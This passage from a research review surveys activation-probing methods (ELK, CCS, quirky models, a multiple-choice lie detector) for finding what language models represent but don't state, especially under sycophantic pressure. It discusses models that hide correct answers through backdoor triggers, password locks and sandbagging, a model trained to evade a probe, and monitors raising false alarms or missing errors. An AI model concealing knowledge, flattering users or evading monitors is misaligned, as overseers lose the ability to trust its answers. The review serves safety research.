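| A stranger says "It's Canberra" without a reason | Sydney | Sydney | Canberra |
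| An official notice says that the vote failed | Canberra | Sydney | Canberra |

If the model's answers match the first column throughout, its behaviour fits persuasion. The user's earlier insistence serves as a further control, because pressure without the news had no effect. The researchers would still need to check that the internal signal had moved, and a premise readout like Ni and Zou's could show whether the model represented the reported vote while answering.

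Researchers could also vary the strength of the counterevidence. If an anonymous forum post reversed the model's answer as easily as the official notice did, the model would have believed the news, but only very weakly.

Now suppose the vote really took place, and developers had trained the model to keep its first answer under pressure. The model might still answer Canberra after the user tells it about the vote. A test that counts only abandoned answers would score this as resistance to sycophancy, even though the user was right.

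## What this means for eliciting latent knowledge

Researchers can tell that a model is wrong about Australia's capital because they know the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked what researchers should do when they don't know the answer. Their report for the Alignment Research Center, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, named the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents, including facts that people can't observe.

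"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a building called the SmartVault, where an AI system guards a diamond. The system's predictor takes the camera's images so far and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then chooses actions whose predicted videos look good to human judges. Some plans might let a thief tamper with the camera so that the video still shows a diamond. To predict that video, the predictor would have to represent the tampering somewhere in its computations.

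One remedy is to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it only on scenes they understand, and two different reporters would do equally well on those. One, a direct translator, converts what the predictor represents into human terms. The other, a human simulator, predicts what a person would conclude from the video. They give different answers only when the video would fool a person. If people make mistakes in the training labels, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

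One proposed fix was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator would use only the video and the actions. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could earn this reward without becoming more honest. It could use the internal state as a random seed to pick one of the situations that fit the video.

### Unexpressed updates as a small case of the problem

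An unexpressed update is a small case of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because the model represents something that its answer leaves out. This is true even if the only cause is a misplaced threshold.

Sycophancy resembles the human simulator more closely, because the output follows what a person believes. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes this connection using the example of a model trained on answers that people have checked. If the checkers made no mistakes, training equally rewards telling the truth and telling questioners what they believe. Asking the model whether it is honest doesn't reveal which behaviour it learned, because it would answer yes either way.

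Sycophancy is a useful test bed because researchers know the right answer and can choose the user's opinion independently of it. They can then check whether a probe follows the truth, the user or the model's output. But the test is easier than the original problem. The user states an opinion in the prompt, while a human simulator has to infer what people would think. People can also answer most of the questions.

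### Contrast-consistent search and its critics

Burns and colleagues tested their label-free truth probe, contrast-consistent search (CCS), on misleading prompts. They also trained it on one task and applied it to others. A probe trained on Amazon reviews was right 71.8% of the time on average, about as often as probes trained on the task itself. This suggests that it had found something more general than a pattern in one dataset.

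Two findings weaken the result with misleading prompts. The probe's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5% when it read UnifiedQA's decoder, which generates the answer, instead of its encoder. Burns and colleagues also found that a prefix of correct answers affected the models in much the same way as a prefix of wrong answers, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the errors.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss can't single out knowledge. Take any yes-no property $h$ of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, and write it as 1 or 0. A probe that outputs $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ has a loss of

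$$\left[h - (1 - (1-h))\right]^2 + \min(h, 1-h)^2 = 0$$

which is the best possible score. The proof doesn't say which property a probe will find in practice. That depends on what stands out in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues tested it on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probe was supposed to identify whether a review was positive. When they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random, many of the probes sorted the prompts by that word instead.

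The next experiment is relevant to sycophancy. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion. The activations still separated positive from negative reviews, but less prominently than they separated Alice's opinions. If the opinion were a user's instead of Alice's, a CCS probe could make a model that was only complying look persuaded. An instruction-tuned model showed the effect clearly only when Alice repeated her view emphatically.

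Herrmann and Levinstein also object to supervised probes. These probes need labeled statements whose truth people agree on, and for such statements "true" and "widely believed" nearly coincide. Dropping the labels doesn't solve this, because "true and widely believed" passes the same coherence test as "true".

They also rebuilt CCS for LLaMA-30B, using simple sentences and their negations. The probes reached a very low loss but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. Some had learned to detect which sentence contained the negation, even though the method's normalisation step was supposed to prevent this.

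CCS also trains its probe towards certainty, whatever the model's own confidence. Suppose a model is 60% confident in a claim. A probe that outputs 0.6 for the claim and 0.4 for its negation has a loss of $0.4^2 = 0.16$, while one that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001. Even a perfect CCS probe could therefore miss an unexpressed update, such as a fall in the model's confidence from 95% to 73%.

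Later work addresses some of these objections. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) changes the normalisation so that prominent but irrelevant features have less influence. This change could help with "Banana" and "Shed", but it doesn't separate what the model knows from what a character in the prompt believes.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, tested 16 models on pairs of harmful and safe statements. They checked whether a CCS probe that accepted one statement also rejected its opposite. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless "ttt". The probe's scores got worse in models that had separated the pairs well, as they should if the probe responds to the meaning of the negation. But a probe that detects how socially acceptable a statement is could also pass this test.

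Herrmann and Levinstein treat whether models have beliefs as an open empirical question, because tracking the truth could help a model predict text.

### Alice, Bob and the "quirky" models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight base models on twelve tasks, giving 96 "quirky" models whose errors they controlled. Each model answered correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and made a systematic error when it contained Bob. On the addition task, for example, a model prompted with Bob's name accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

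The main test imitates the problem of the SmartVault. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, then applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The probes had seen neither hard questions nor Bob. The researchers measured how much of the gap between Bob's answers and the truth each probe recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{probe}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

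The floor, an AUC of 0.53, comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling, 0.87, from one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method, a supervised probe that read both possible answers to each question, reached 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap. The main attraction of CCS is that it can use unlabelled questions, but adding them made it worse here. It recovered 54% of the gap when it trained on Alice's easy questions and only 15% when it trained on all the questions.

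Probes in the middle layers usually continued to give the correct answer in Bob's prompts, but probes in later layers sometimes switched to Bob's answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe's accuracy on its training distribution was close to the best achieved at any layer.

An anomaly detector trained only on the probes' readings for Alice's easy questions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUC of up to 0.95. Some of this performance may come from the name itself, since the detector still reached 0.69 to 0.90 on questions about capital cities, where the models had barely learned Bob's errors.

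*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeated these experiments with recurrent networks, a different kind of language model. A bigger uncertainty is whether the results apply to errors that a model wasn't deliberately trained to make, since the fine-tuning rewarded correct answers for Alice and may have kept the truth unusually easy to read.

### Facts that a model recognises but doesn't produce

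Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for hidden knowledge in three ordinary models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measure knowledge of a fact by taking every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, and counting how often a score ranks the correct one higher:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs ranked correctly}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

External scores use only the model's output probabilities, while internal scores can use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher $K$ than every external one.

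One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The name is confusing because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The two correct and four incorrect candidate answers make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Gemma-2-9B's probability of writing each answer was higher for the correct one in three pairs, its probability of calling each answer true was higher in five, and a probe scored the correct answer higher in all eight.

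Gekhman and colleagues asked about 1,700 questions of this kind and sampled 1,000 answers to each, adding the correct answer if it hadn't come up. They trained the probe on different facts, mostly ones the model could already answer. The probe beat every external score in all three models, by 40% on average, ranging from 14% in Llama to 57% in Gemma. On 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above all the wrong ones even though the model had never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

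A misplaced threshold can't explain the gap between the probe and the external scores, because adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change the ranking. But the comparison still gives the probe an unfair advantage, because it was trained on labelled examples and the external scores were not. The definition also covers every possible external score, and the study tested only three. A classifier trained on the output probabilities might close some of the gap.

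Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates, so much of the hidden knowledge was useful only once someone else had supplied the answer.

### What the model has just read

Gekhman and colleagues studied facts learned in training, but a belief update depends on information in the conversation. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) decode that kind of information in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. For the input "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", their probes should recover who lives where.

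The method first trains separate probes for names, countries, occupations and foods. At each token, a probe either picks a value from its list or reports that none is present. In a text about Alice from Laos and Bob from Peru, the probes find both people and both countries, but not which country goes with which person. To pair them, the method uses a part of the activations that works like a matching tag on "Alice" and "Laos".

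To find the tags, the researchers blurred them until the model could only guess who lived where. They then made small changes, $x$ to a name's activation and $y$ to a country's, and measured the model's average probability of a correct answer, $F(x, y)$. The matrix

$$H \approx \nabla_x \nabla_y F(x, y)$$

shows which pairs of changes restore the link. The probes use it to match each country, occupation or food with a person.

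Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. The probes performed within 10% of asking the model directly. The researchers then tested three situations in which the model's answers misrepresented the text because of instructions planted in the prompt, a trained backdoor or gender bias. In each case, the probes were more faithful to the text than the answers were.

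The paper gives sycophancy as one of its motives but doesn't test for it. If a user writes that Sydney is Australia's capital, a probe that faithfully decodes the text should recover that claim whether or not the model accepts it. To test for sycophancy, the method would have to be extended to also recover who made the claim and whether the model treats it as true. The tests were also limited to one 13-billion-parameter model, texts about two people, and fixed lists of possible values.

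### A lie detector for multiple-choice answers

Police examiners sometimes show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and look for a stronger bodily response to the true one. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapts this idea in a method called the Probe of Internal Recognition (PIR). It takes questions that the model answers correctly under normal conditions and reads the activation at the last token of each option. The recognition direction $w$ is the average difference between the correct option and the wrong ones. For a new question, PIR gives option $j$ the score

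$$r_j = x_j \cdot w$$

where $x_j$ is the option's activation, and picks the option with the highest score.

Dingeto tested PIR on several kinds of models that withheld correct answers. Some were told to answer wrongly, and others were trained to fail unless the prompt contained a trigger or password. In a "circuit-broken" model, training had disrupted the output on dangerous topics. The table compares how often PIR picked the correct option with how often it did so on questions the model couldn't answer. Guessing would give 0.25.

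| Condition | Correct option picked | Unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Told to answer wrongly (eight models) | 0.70–0.87 | 0.28–0.40 |
| Trained to fail without a trigger | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Trained to imitate a weaker model | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Password-locked | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Circuit-broken | 0.90 | about 0.30 |
| Knowledge removed by "unlearning" | 0.39 | 0.35 |

The abstract gives a range of 0.85 to 0.93 across all forms of concealment, but that range leaves out the model that imitated a weaker one and several of the prompted models. Recognition was still well above the baseline in every condition except unlearning, where the low score suggests that the answer was no longer available to read.

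The controls address the concern that PIR only detects the model's output. On two-option questions, a probe can find the truth by detecting which wrong answer the model chose and picking the other. One such probe scored 0.985 but dropped to chance when Dingeto trained it on honest answers and tested it on dishonest ones, a test that PIR passed. Adding the recognition direction to a wrong option made Gemma-2-9B choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The direction can therefore influence the answer, though the model may not normally depend on it.

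Dingeto describes PIR as "reference-free" because it needs no separate honest model or collection of true statements. It does need questions with known answers, although a version without labels worked nearly as well. Dingeto also argues that comparing options within a question prevents PIR from picking up an irrelevant feature. This comparison wouldn't be enough under social pressure, because the option a user endorses also stands out from the others.

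Nobody has yet reported using PIR on sycophancy. A fair test would put the user's claim before the options, because text in these models can affect only the positions after it. If the claim came after the options, as the physician's hint did in the study by Joswin and colleagues, PIR's reading at the options would be identical with and without it. The unchanged reading would then look as if the model had kept its belief despite the user's pressure.

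### Beliefs that may not predate the question

Listing the options again after the user's claim would also let the claim affect PIR's reading. But, as Shkolnikov found with follow-up questions, researchers may then read something that was not there before the options were repeated.

Shkolnikov applied this argument to a study in which a model seemed to change its mind about a secret during a guessing game. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B showed similar drift when the prompt told them to choose a secret option but no choice appeared in the text. When the prompt stated the choice, the models assigned it about 99.9% probability, and the drift almost disappeared. A changing report is therefore poor evidence of a changing belief unless researchers know that the model had a belief to report.

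Reading activations doesn't automatically avoid this. CCS adds "Yes" or "No" to the question, Gekhman and colleagues add a candidate answer, and PIR needs a list of options. These additions do little harm when studying facts learned in training, since the model's ability to recognise Canberra was in its weights before anyone asked. They matter more when studying an update, because the added word "Canberra" might make the model weigh the user's argument, in which case the researchers would have caused the update they report.

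A stricter test reads the model's activations at a position before any added question, as Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues did at the line break after the first answer. But Burns and colleagues note that the truth of a statement can be read only if the model is actively evaluating it. The test therefore can't recover a verdict on a claim the model hasn't yet considered.

### What a monitor could catch

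The simplest monitor compares the probe's answer with the stated one and raises an alarm when they differ. Dingeto's version subtracts the score of the option the model chose, $r_{\hat{y}}$, from the highest score:

$$D = \max_j r_j - r_{\hat{y}}$$

If Canberra scores 2.1 and Sydney 0.4, an answer of Sydney gives $D = 1.7$ and an answer of Canberra gives 0.

Dingeto tested whether $D$ could separate wrong answers that concealed knowledge from those given in ignorance. $D$ had an AUC of 0.718 on the model trained to fail without a trigger, compared with 0.645 for a detector based only on the model's outputs. Activations were most useful when the model was confident in its false answer. In one test, the output-based detector fell from 0.99 to 0.68 as that confidence rose, while the activation-based one stayed near 0.95. Combining the two detectors worked best on the password-locked and circuit-broken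 models.

The Canberra example shows which errors to expect from a monitor that only looks for disagreement.

| What happened | Probe | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model complied with a mistaken user | Canberra | Sydney | Correct alarm |
| The user asked for a story set in another world | Canberra | Sydney | False alarm |
| The probe learned to read the user's opinion | Sydney | Canberra | False alarm |
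| The truth signal flipped during the conversation | Sydney | Sydney | Missed error |
| The model became less sure of Canberra | Canberra | Canberra | Missed update |

Catching the missed update in the last row requires comparing the strength of the signal before and after the user's message.

Even a fairly accurate monitor could raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 200 of 10,000 answers conflict with what the model represents. A monitor that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would raise 160 correct alarms and 490 false ones. An alarm is therefore a reason to check the answer, for instance by repeating the question without the user's claim or asking a person to look. Replacing the answer with the probe's is harder to justify, especially since votes read from activations were no more accurate than stated votes after the first round of Ni and Zou's debates. Mallen and colleagues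 note that a probe can still help if it makes different mistakes from the model and its human supervisors.

Before relying on such a monitor, developers should test it with users who are right as often as they are wrong, so that the user's opinion does not predict the truth. The monitor should also outperform the logit margin and a classifier that uses only the visible text. Interventions can show whether the signal affects the answer, since a model may encode a verdict that it never uses. Developers should test long conversations separately, because they can reverse the truth signal.

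Developers would have to repeat these tests after further training. Error signals survived the post-training that Pandey studied, but Dingeto trained a model specifically to evade PIR. The model still answered 71% of questions correctly when given its trigger. Without the trigger, PIR picked the correct option 34% of the time, close to the 31% baseline for unknown questions. Using a probe's alarms as a training signal could accidentally teach a model to evade detection too, instead of reporting what it represents.

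Researchers still can't score a probe on questions that nobody can answer. One substitute, which Mallen and colleagues call "sandwiching", is to train the probe on labels from non-experts and have experts grade it. A probe that had only learned what non-experts would say would fail on the questions they get wrong. But a probe that had learned what experts would say would pass, even though it could miss the tampering in the SmartVault if the video fooled experts too.
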